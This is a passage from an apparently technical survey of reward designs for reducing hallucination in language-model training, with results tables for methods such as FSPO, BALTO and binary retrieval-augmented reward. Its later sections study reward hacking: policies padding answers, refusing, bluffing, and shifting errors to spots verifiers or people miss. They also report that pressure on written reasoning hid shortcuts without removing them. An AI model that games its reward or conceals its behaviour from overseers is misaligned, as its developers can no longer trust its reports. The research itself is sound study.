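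| Model and reward | Average precision | Correct facts per HotpotQA answer | Wrong facts per HotpotQA answer | Biographies answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 63.8% | 9.1 | 4.8 | 73% |
| Whole answer | 65.1% | 8.1 | 4.3 | 65% |
| Sentence | 65.5% | 7.9 | 4.2 | 64% |
| Statement | 66.8% | 7.3 | 3.7 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 63.9% | 4.6 | 2.4 | 84% |
| Whole answer | 64.7% | 3.6 | 1.4 | 88% |
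| Sentence | 66.9% | 5.3 | 2.2 | 92% |
| Statement | 68.6% | 6.2 | 2.1 | 79% |

This is a cleaner test than most because it changes where the reward is applied but keeps the same kind of label. Statement rewards gave the highest average precision for both models. But for Qwen, each finer level of reward brought fewer correct facts and more refusals, so part of the gain came from answering less. More encouragingly, Llama gave more correct facts and fewer wrong ones on HotpotQA than before training. The two question sets had only 256 and 191 test questions, so differences of about a point may be noise.

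Using the policy as judge saves the memory a separate reward model would need, but the policy could learn to approve its own mistakes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no sign of it in short training runs. Llama's average precision was 68.6% when it judged itself and between 66.3% and 67.9% with a fixed judge. With two of the fixed judges, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the number of correct facts per biography fell from 17.6 to 6.8 and 5.7, respectively, which average precision doesn't reflect. With Llama as its own judge, the number was 17.3.

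### FSPO: flipping the sign for each sentence

Models that reason at length before answering can reach a correct answer through false statements. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) addresses this with FSPO, which uses an existing hallucination detector, HHEM-2.1, to check each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence. A sentence $z$ scores $R(z)=1$ if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. A response's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

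GRPO converts that reward into one advantage $A_i$ for the whole of answer $i$. FSPO then changes its sign where the sentence label disagrees. The rule amounts to

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} |A_i|\,R(z) & \text{if } R(z)=\pm 1\\ A_i & \text{if } R(z)=0\end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the sentence that contains token $t$. A supported sentence always becomes more likely and a contradicted one less likely, even in an answer that did badly or well overall.

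The size of the update still depends on the whole answer. If a rollout scores close to its group's average, $A_i$ is near zero and a false sentence in it gets almost no penalty. Neutral tokens also keep the whole-answer advantage. If FSPO's labels could pick out the individual tokens in the 200-token example, the advantages would sum to −80 for an answer with $A_i=-1$ and to +192 for one with $A_i=1$. Because $R(z)$ is 0 for anything the evidence doesn't mention, training makes an invented detail more likely whenever the answer scores above the group's average.

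Li and Ng also argue that sentence labels help a policy escape when it is stuck on one wrong answer, since rewarding only the final answer would give it no signal. This works if the policy's rollouts reach the wrong answer through different reasoning. If the rollouts are identical, they all earn the same reward, so $A_i$ is zero and the labels have no sign to flip.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on the HaluEval question set rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Some of this gain could come from ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data rather than from the sentence labels, so they also trained with GRPO, both with the final-answer reward alone and with the sentence scores added to it. FSPO outperformed both versions of GRPO on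 HaluEval and mathematics throughout training, and its responses were about as long as those from GRPO with the final-answer reward alone.

HaluEval, however, is weak evidence about a model's own writing, because the model chooses which of two given answers is correct. The starting score of 48.0% is therefore no better than guessing. Some other models in the comparison scored below 15%, which suggests that many of their responses failed for reasons other than false beliefs, such as not following the expected format. None of Li and Ng's three hallucination tests counts the false claims in a long answer.

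### BALTO: balanced credit

BALTO, published in June 2026, applies the balanced rule from the first table. Let $N^-$ be the number of wrong tokens in an answer and $N^+$ the number of supported ones. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } t \text{ is wrong}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if } t \text{ is supported}\\ 0 & \text{if } t \text{ is neutral}\end{cases}$$

If an answer has no wrong tokens, every advantage is zero, so training does not reward adding safe claims to it. If an answer has no supported tokens, only the penalties apply. The rest of the algorithm follows GRPO's clipped objective but averages over only the factual tokens.

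The labels come from a prompted verifier, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, rather than a specially trained scorer. It reads the answer and the reference documents, lists the claims, gives a verdict on each and quotes the shortest wrong fragment. Software then matches the fragment to tokens. If an answer says that revenue "declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the figure is wrong, "11.4%" gets −1 and the rest of the claim counts as neutral. Unlike FSPO, BALTO treats a claim that the documents don't mention as a hallucination. Asking for the fragments adds about 1% to training step time, because the verifier already has to find the error to judge the claim.

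BALTO also differs from RLFH in not passing penalties back to earlier tokens. In the Bush answer, it would penalize only "2008", so the policy would learn to put something else there, but not which year is correct or that it should leave the date out. This is probably reasonable when the correct figure is in a document that the policy can read. It may work less well for answers from memory, where the policy may not know the right year. Li and colleagues suggest retrieving evidence for such answers but haven't tested this.

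#### The main comparison

Li and colleagues compared the methods on FinLLM-Eval, on RAGTruth and on ConFiQA, whose documents contradict well-known facts. They measured faithfulness, the share of answers with no hallucinated claims, and informativeness, the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. The combined score is the product of the two. Each cell below gives the combined score, faithfulness and informativeness, in that order, in percent.

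| Model and training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 68.2 / 68.2 / 100 | 40.4 / 40.4 / 100 | 34.6 / 34.6 / 100 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 90.0 / 94.5 / 95.2 | 67.9 / 92.0 / 73.8 | 46.9 / 91.7 / 51.1 |
| FSPO | 92.2 / 94.8 / 97.3 | 62.1 / 73.1 / 84.9 | 48.7 / 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO | 93.8 / 97.5 / 96.2 | 70.0 / 98.4 / 71.1 | 53.6 / 92.5 / 57.9 |
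| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 80.3 / 80.3 / 100 | 62.2 / 62.2 / 100 | 57.1 / 57.1 / 100 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 81.7 / 88.0 / 92.8 | 47.4 / 93.1 / 50.9 | 34.1 / 78.2 / 43.6 |
| FSPO | 94.4 / 95.8 / 98.5 | 50.0 / 87.3 / 57.3 | 33.2 / 77.4 / 42.9 |
| BALTO | 95.2 / 99.0 / 96.2 | 53.3 / 94.0 / 56.7 | 37.3 / 88.7 / 42.1 |

BALTO has the highest faithfulness in all six comparisons and the best combined score of any trained model. But most of the improvement in Qwen3-8B does not depend on token-level credit. On RAGTruth, GRPO raised the combined score from 40.4 to 67.9 with one reward per answer, the share of the answer's claims that were correct. BALTO scored 2.1 points higher than that. On average, BALTO beat the best competing method in each comparison by 2.7 points.

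Some of the gaps reflect very few answers. The FinLLM-Eval percentages in the main comparison are all consistent with a test set of 133 questions. If the set is that size, BALTO with Qwen3-8B leads GRPO by one answer in faithfulness (92.5% against 91.7%) and by nine in informativeness.

The FSPO rows test that method's sign-flipping rule, not the original system. Li and colleagues applied the rule to claims instead of reasoning sentences, left out the reward for a correct final answer, and took the labels from the same Qwen verifier that BALTO uses. This makes the comparison of credit rules fairer, but it gives little evidence of how FSPO performs in the setting it was designed for.

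With Qwen3-4B, the untrained model has a higher combined score than BALTO on two of the three benchmarks (62.2 against 53.3 on RAGTruth, and 57.1 against 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval). This is partly because the untrained model's answers are the reference for informativeness, so it scores 100% by definition. A fresh set of answers from the same model would often contain fewer claims and would score well below 100%. The measure also seems to count false claims, so an answer that drops one false claim and keeps everything else would count as less informative. The result therefore doesn't prove that training made the smaller model worse. Still, on FinLLM-Eval, 42% of BALTO's answers with Qwen3-8B and 58% with Qwen3-4B had fewer claims than the untrained model's answers, and the score doesn't show how many of the missing claims were true.

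#### Checks on the verifier

The model that supplies BALTO's labels also measures faithfulness in the final evaluation, so training and evaluation share its mistakes. In a check of 90 answers against human annotations, it found 92.4% of the hallucinated claims, but only 81.3% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. Nearly one in five of the claims that BALTO penalizes may therefore not be hallucinated. The model identified the wrong words within correctly flagged claims with 94.6% precision and 89.8% recall.

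Some of the other tests don't use that verifier. ConFiQA is scored by a rule that compares each answer with a key. Qwen3-8B's accuracy there rose from 70.6% to 80.2% with BALTO, compared with 74.4% for GRPO and 66.4% for FSPO, but Qwen3-4B's rose only from 36.8% to 38.6% with BALTO. On MT-RAG, a set of multi-turn conversations with reference answers, BALTO's answers shared more words with the references than GRPO's or FSPO's did. For RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared whole answers. It chose GRPO's or FSPO's answer over BALTO's less than half the time in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was GRPO on FinLLM-Eval with Qwen3-4B, at 57.7%. Ties seem to count as losses for BALTO's rival, so these figures somewhat favor BALTO.

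#### Changing the balance

Li and colleagues varied the reward for supported tokens while keeping the penalty for wrong ones at −1. With no reward, Qwen3-8B's combined score on FinLLM-Eval fell from 53.6 to 28.2 and informativeness fell from 57.9% to 36.1%, as expected if the policy learned to say less. With a fixed reward of +1, informativeness rose to 77.4% but faithfulness fell from 92.5% to 49.6%. This fits the concern about padding, since more claims bring more chances of error. However, a fixed reward of +0.3 gave a lower combined score than either no reward or +1, both on FinLLM-Eval (25.3) and on RAGTruth.

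They also tried halving and doubling the balanced reward, which gave combined scores of 38.0 and 48.8. Zero-sum credit was the best setting they tested, but it has not been proven optimal, and the best ratio might differ for another model or task.

Penalizing each hallucinated claim in full, rather than only its shortest wrong fragment, lowered the combined score on FinLLM-Eval from 53.6 to 38.6. Faithfulness and informativeness each dropped by about ten points. When the figure in a revenue claim is wrong, penalizing the whole claim also penalizes the words for the company, the year and the direction of change, which the policy needs to state the correct figure.

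#### What label errors cost

A trained scorer would make more mistakes than this verifier, so it is useful to know which kinds matter. Li and colleagues added random errors to the labels for FinLLM-Eval:

| Labels | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens marked wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

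False alarms did far more damage than misses, and left the policy with a combined score slightly below the untrained model's 34.6. Supported tokens outnumber wrong ones, so the same error rate mislabels more of them. In the 200-token example, missing 20% of the wrong tokens means missing about one, whereas mislabeling 20% of the supported ones adds 12 false marks to the 4 correct ones. Three quarters of the penalties would then fall on supported tokens. The false marks would also distort the rewards, because the balancing rule would raise the reward for each remaining supported token from 0.07 to 0.33.

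A cautious threshold therefore seems better for this kind of training than one that catches every error. Even a false-alarm rate of 10%, as with the LoRA probe described earlier, could harm training. Unlike in this experiment, real scorers' mistakes are not random. If misses are random, the policy still gets penalized for the same kind of error in other rollouts, but a scorer that always misses invented citations would never penalize them.

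#### The variance theorem

Li and colleagues prove that BALTO's updates can be less noisy than those of GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. If answers have length $T$, the ratio of the two variances satisfies

$$\frac{V_{\text{BALTO}}}{V_{\text{GRPO}}} \le \frac{4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]}{T}$$

If nearly every 200-token answer had 4 wrong tokens, the bound would be 0.32, so BALTO's variance would be at most about a third of GRPO's. The bound depends on the square of the number of wrong tokens, so the guarantee weakens as answers get longer, even if the error rate stays the same. A 1,000-token answer with the same 2% error rate has 20 wrong tokens, which raises the bound to 1.6, and BALTO's variance is then no longer guaranteed to be lower than GRPO's.

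The proof assumes that, for given labels, the gradients of different tokens share the same covariance matrix up to a correlation factor, and that the average correlation between tokens is not negative. It leaves out variation due to differences in labels between answers. It also applies to raw sums of gradients, before the algorithm clips them or divides by length. The division matters because BALTO divides by the number of factual tokens, here 64, while GRPO divides by all 200. Including it raises the bound in the first example from 0.32 to 3.1. Li and colleagues describe the theorem as motivation, not as a tight guarantee for the algorithm they ran.

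In training on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients were much smaller than those of the whole-answer methods, with an average norm of 0.020 compared with 0.145 to 0.214. Small gradients are expected when most tokens have an advantage of zero, and they don't necessarily have a better signal-to-noise ratio. The ablations are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### Token rewards without token labels

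RLFH, FSPO and BALTO all check text against documents. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning methods for hallucination largely depend on external knowledge in this way. Other methods derive finer rewards from a reward model trained on coarser judgements, so they need neither documents nor token labels.

The simplest approach is to score an answer as it grows and credit each part with the change in the score. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for sentences. The reward for a sentence is the score of the text up to its end minus the score up to its start. If every sentence counted equally, these differences would add up to the whole-answer score and training would be the same as with that score alone, so the reward model also learns a weight for each sentence.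 The reward model trains on ordinary preference pairs, and it beat a whole-answer reward model by 2.7% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer.

An ordinary reward model's scores partway through an answer are close to meaningless, because training uses only the last one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss to fix this:

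$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + 0.01\sum_{k}\big(r_k - \bar r_K\big)^2 + 0.1\sum_{k}\big(r_{k-1}-\bar r_k\big)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the score after token $k$, $r_K$ is the final score, and a bar marks a value that training treats as a fixed target. The sums cover both answers in the pair. The first term makes each score predict the final one, and the second discourages jumps between neighboring tokens. Given only the first half of each answer, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better answer 84.7% of the time, up from 51.1%, while its accuracy on full answers stayed at about 92.5%. In one example, an answer lists the Fibonacci sequence with 10 in place of 8, and the score drops sharply at the wrong number.

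The score in that example predicts how much people will like the finished answer, so it may fall because of an awkward phrase or an unwanted digression as well as a false date. Nikulkov's only evidence about factual accuracy comes from RewardBench 2, where the model picks the most accurate of several whole answers. The new loss raised the score on this test from 59.8 to 60.0 for the Llama model and from 72.6 to 73.7 for Qwen3-32B, but lowered it from 67.6 to 66.5 for Qwen3-14B. In the PPO experiments, the intermediate scores served as the value model and the reward still came from the final token. The resulting policy matched an ordinary PPO policy in general quality, but Nikulkov did not test it for hallucination.

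Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a reward model that scores each step of a solution and need no further training of that model. They estimate how much the step's score would change if a blank token replaced token $i$:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R^{\top}(e_i - e_{\varnothing}),\qquad r_i = R_s\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\right)$$

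The vectors $e_i$ and $e_\varnothing$ represent the token and the blank inside the reward model, $R$ is the score as a function of those vectors, and $R_s$ is its value for the step. The constant $\eta$ was 0.5, and the sum covers the tokens in the step. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all tokens. GRPO adds $r_i$ to the usual advantage.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% with rewards for the final answer alone, 50.6% with step rewards added, and 53.8% with token rewards instead of step rewards. The choice of reward model mattered about as much, as weaker ones lowered the average to 52.4% and 50.0%.

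The formula would do little to reduce dilution in a factual answer. If a step scores −1, every token in it gets a reward between −1 and −1.5, so the correct words around a false date would still receive most of the total penalty. Wu, Tan and colleagues also tried using the sign of each token's influence, so that helpful tokens in a bad step would be penalized less than harmful ones, but accuracy fell to 52.6%. They tested mathematics, code and questions about images, while Qiu and colleagues evaluated general preference. Neither group measured hallucination, so we don't know whether these token rewards would reduce false claims in long answers. That depends first on whether the original reward model can detect a false claim.

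## How models exploit a hallucination penalty

The training rules described so far all base the reward on a measurement of hallucination, and a policy can improve that measurement without getting better at telling true from false. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to compression. A developer wants answers that are accurate and useful in many ways, but training requires a single number. Very different answers can then earn the same score, and training shifts the policy toward those that are easiest to produce.

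Take the earlier answer with 20 claims, five of them false, and suppose that the reward is factual precision.

| What the policy does | Supported claims / claims checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 15 / 20 | 75% |
| Corrects the five errors | 20 / 20 | 100% |
| Keeps only its three safest claims | 3 / 3 | 100% |
| Adds 20 true but irrelevant claims | 35 / 40 | 88% |
| Makes the false claims too vague to check | 15 / 15 | 100% |
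| Refuses to answer | 0 / 0 | undefined |

Correcting errors is the hardest of these changes because the policy must have learned the right facts. Often the best it can do is leave out a false claim, and the reader is better off without it. The penalty causes problems when the policy also removes true claims, or adds new ones only to improve the ratio of true to false claims.

### Saying less and refusing

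A policy can raise its reward by writing less, especially when the reward is all-or-nothing, because an answer with fewer claims is more likely to be free of errors.

Wang, Yang and colleagues saw this when they rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, only for error-free answers. In early runs, its answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, which stopped the most extreme cases, but the finished model still made only 8.6 claims per answer, down from 19.4. Its win rate against a fixed competitor also fell from 4.6% to 1.6% on creative-writing prompts, where hallucination hardly matters.

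Refusing to answer is the extreme form of saying less. *Only Say What You Know* includes a baseline that trains models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong. On five sets of long-answer questions, the average F1@K of Qwen3-8B fell from 65.6% to 30.2%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 61.5% to 24.2%. F1@K scores a refusal as zero, so we can't tell from these averages whether the remaining answers became more accurate. But a model that is unsure of someone's date of birth may know a good deal about their career, and it omits that too when it refuses to write the biography.

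### True facts that do not answer the question

Rewarding the number of supported claims discourages short answers but encourages padding. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their policy who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then offered to explain immigration law instead and listed many correct facts about it. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but told the user almost nothing about Wildes.

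Their remedy was a reward with three parts:

$$R(y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the evidence supports. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. This also favors longer answers, since one correct claim scores 0.5 and fifty score 0.98. The second term rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B. The starting model is also the judge during training, and GPT-4o measures the win rate afterwards.

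Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then trained policies with different combinations of the terms. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
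| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together produced the best factuality figures, but the judge rated the resulting answers the worst. Adding the detail term barely changed the number of unsupported claims. Precision rose from 69.7% to 74.5% because the policy made about eight more true claims per answer, and the researchers found that many of these were general statements with little bearing on the question.

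The detail term can explain little of this. At $\lambda=0.01$, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the accompanying rise in precision adds around 0.04. Padding therefore raises the reward mainly through the precision term, and some of the difference between the two runs may be chance.

The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with using precision alone. Padding was still possible, and the win rate fell below 50% again when the weight on detail was ten times as large. These results depend on GPT-4o's preferences, as people did not check the answers.

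An aggregate score can also hide padding. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to cite reasons in a task where an exact program could check whether each reason mattered. The model trained against more lenient verifiers while the exact program scored every rollout in the background. It learned to pad its lists of reasons, and it also did so on other test data, where the F1 score hid the padding. Factual questions have no such exact program, so a developer who watches only F1 could miss the same problem.

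### Claims that the verifier cannot check

A policy can also move its errors to places the verifier doesn't check. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) sets up a simple case in which a model earns a reward for claiming that a statement is derivable or a program is correct, whether or not the claim is true. The honest alternative is often to refute the statement, but this earns a reward only if the model supplies a certificate that software can check. Models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less. The incentive to bluff thus depends on how hard the truthful answer is to give, as well as on the difference in reward.

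Verifiers for factual text also have weaknesses. VeriScore skips opinions and advice and gives trivial claims full credit. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a policy trained on VeriScore replaced informative details with broad statements that were hard to get wrong. A verifier that checks only for contradictions also misses invented details that its documents don't mention.

Adding a crude check to a reward can increase reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-reading models to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model then judged how often the outputs exploited the reward. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the rate was 42.6% when the reward covered only the form of the output and strongly favored refusals. It fell to 25.5% when the reward also compared answers with a reference. Adding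 a keyword check for visual evidence raised it to 27.7%, and raised the rate on ambiguous questions from 30.6% to 36.7%. The model could pass the keyword check by mentioning objects, whether or not it had used the image. In a separate chart-reading task, using a vision-language model to judge the meaning of the evidence reduced such hacking.

#### Errors that people miss

Human verifiers also find some errors hard to see. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) distinguish obvious hallucinations in image descriptions, such as calling a cloudy sky "clear and cloudless", from elusive ones, such as calling a boat "wooden" when its material is hard to make out. They sorted the examples by having 65 volunteers judge whether statements matched images, with five people per item and a 20-second limit.

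Pang and colleagues first trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and a reward for correct answers only. Accuracy on their test set rose from 60.7% to 77.3%. They then asked ten people to judge erroneous sentences from the model's image descriptions, 100 from before training and 100 from after it. The people caught 70% of the earlier errors but only 60% of the later ones.

Training removed about 58% of the policy's errors on the obvious questions and 36% on the elusive ones, so the remaining errors would be harder to spot even if the policy had not learned to hide anything. The number of errors that readers miss may even have fallen. Applying the detection rates to the error rates on the test set suggests that about 12% of answers before training contained an error that people would miss, compared with 9% afterwards, though this is only a rough estimate because the tasks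 differ. Still, a reader who has learned to trust the improved model is less likely to notice its errors.

The proposed remedy, DAPO-V, gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and an incorrect one

$$-\frac{\lambda}{p_H}\,(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly, $p_H$ is the share of training questions with such data, and $\lambda$ rises whenever the weighted error rate exceeds a chosen budget. If one volunteer in five judged the boat correctly, an error about it gets a weight of 0.8. An error about the sky that all five caught gets a weight of zero. After this training, accuracy was 79.0% and people caught 77.2% of the remaining errors. With 100 sentences per model and ten judges, the exact percentages are uncertain.

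#### Penalizing the description of a shortcut

A penalty can also remove the signs of bad behavior without removing the behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

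The comparison suggests that the pressure suppressed the mentions. It doesn't show that the pressure caused more shortcuts, which might have become more common anyway. The run didn't involve factual claims, but a hallucination scorer that reacts to a claim's wording could have a similar effect, teaching the model to drop a phrase such as "if I remember correctly" but keep the doubtful date.

### Binary retrieval-augmented reward: the case for a coarser score

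*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by Chen, Asai and colleagues (first published in October 2025), argues that a finer reward may be the wrong goal if graded scores invite so much gaming. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR) gives an answer 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The prompts come from real conversations with OpenAI models. Up to ten web pages per prompt were collected in advance through Google, and prompts with fewer than three usable pages were dropped. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages for each rollout, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them. Because it doesn't split the answer into claims, the check is two to four times faster than VeriScore. The policy is then trained with GRPO.

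A binary score gives no partial credit, so a model can't raise it by padding an answer with safe claims. Suppose a policy adds five safe claims to an answer with 20 claims, five of them false. Precision rises from 75% to 80%, so a graded reward encourages the padding, while the binary reward stays at 0 until every contradiction is gone. But correcting four of the five errors also leaves the binary reward at 0, and if all the rollouts for a prompt contain a contradiction, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

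The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The first four numeric columns are hallucination rates, so lower is better. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a language model judges the quality of answers.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 |
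| Judge of general quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0 |
| Graded VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 |

Biographies and WildHallucinations test long answers, while PopQA and GPQA test short ones. The drop in hallucination rate that the paper highlights, from 76.2% to 45.8%, is for biographies only. The average across both long-answer sets fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of 39%. The abstract also reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer" incorrect answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these figures are differences in percentage points.

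The binary reward's advantage is clearest on AlpacaEval, where it lowered the score by 1.4% in relative terms, from 54.7 to 53.9, while the graded reward lowered it by 22.8%. The two were much closer on hallucination in long answers, averaging 37.5% for the binary reward and 40.6% for the graded one, and were almost level on WildHallucinations. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the binary reward had a larger lead in long answers (37.7% against 46.9%), but the graded reward lowered the AlpacaEval score less, from 41.7 to 38.4.

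#### What the policy learned to leave out

Binary RAR made answers shorter, cutting the number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The shortening was mostly desirable because nearly all the claims that disappeared were wrong.

On short questions, the policy learned to abstain, because "I don't know" contradicts no document and so receives the full reward. It abstained on 55% of PopQA questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while the share of all questions it got right fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers prompted it to guess, it performed as well as before training, so training had not removed its knowledge of the answers.

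The KL penalty, not the reward, has to keep the policy from abstaining on everything. In one ablation with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy wrote answers that were too short and uninformative, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 fixed the problem. The main runs used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, so the right setting seems to vary by model, and developers have to find it by trial.

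Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three variants, all of which lowered answer quality. Grading answers by the share of claims that were not contradicted led to true but less relevant statements. Having the same verifier grade answers from 0 to 10 led the policy toward styles that the verifier scored highly. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score with a threshold of 0.5 did not help, but that threshold is lenient because an answer can pass with half its claims unsupported. The result is therefore little evidence about how an all-or-nothing score based on claims would perform.

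#### How far the result goes

The experiment compares pass-or-fail scores with graded scores, each given to a whole answer, so neither identifies the wrong words. A fair test of token-level credit would use the same verifier's findings twice, once as a single score and once as marks on the tokens. Because this experiment didn't do that, it doesn't settle whether BALTO or a similar method would be better or worse than binary RAR.

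The graded baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. It appears to reward only the share of supported claims, without the relevance term that raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' ablation. The researchers also may not have applied the same stopping rule to both policies. Their rule was to stop training when any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but the graded model they report had lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval.

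*Only Say What You Know*, an outside comparison, retrained several models with each reward and found a smaller difference between the two in F1@K. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 61.5% to 68.1% with binary RAR and to 68.0% with the graded reward. For Qwen3-8B, both methods ended within half a percentage point of the untrained model's 65.6%. These results don't measure general answer quality, where binary RAR had its main advantage.

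### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the usual reference, measured the general pattern behind these cases before researchers began to train on factuality. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have been too expensive, so the experiment used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. Other reward models, the proxies, were trained on the gold model's labels, and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy was trained against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

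For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),\qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient). The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The constant $\alpha$ could stay the same for all sizes of proxy, while $\beta$ was smaller for larger ones. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the peak comes at $d=4.5$ with a gold score of 1.8. If a better proxy lowers $\beta$ to 0.3, the policy can go on to $d=10.3$ and reach 3.1. A larger reward model thus postpones the decline but doesn't abolish it.

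DPO can be over-optimised even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that quality again declined once training had moved the policy too far. The preference pairs are themselves a proxy, since a limited set of comparisons can only partly capture what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the distance a policy can safely move as dependent on the preference data, and researchers are still looking for a reliable law. Since training can over-optimise against either a scorer in the loop or a fixed set of pairs, both approaches still need a held-out measure of quality.

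### Defences and their costs

The defence that needs the least extra computation, almost none, is to train less, by using a stronger KL penalty or stopping earlier. But a stronger KL penalty limits corrections as well as exploits, and choosing when to stop requires a second measure that the policy isn't trained on.

A relevance judge requires at least one more model call per rollout. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a small model for this and still saw an improvement when GPT-4o evaluated the results, which suggests the judge doesn't need to be very strong.

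#### Checklists

Rubric rewards give credit for covering the points that a particular question calls for. Wang, Yang and colleagues add their checklist score to grounding and relevance terms:

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}}$$

$G$ is 1 if the answer has no unsupported or contradictory sentence, $C$ is the coverage score described earlier, and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. Because the terms add up, an answer with one error can still earn credit for coverage. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

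| Reward | Error-free answers | Coverage | Claims | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
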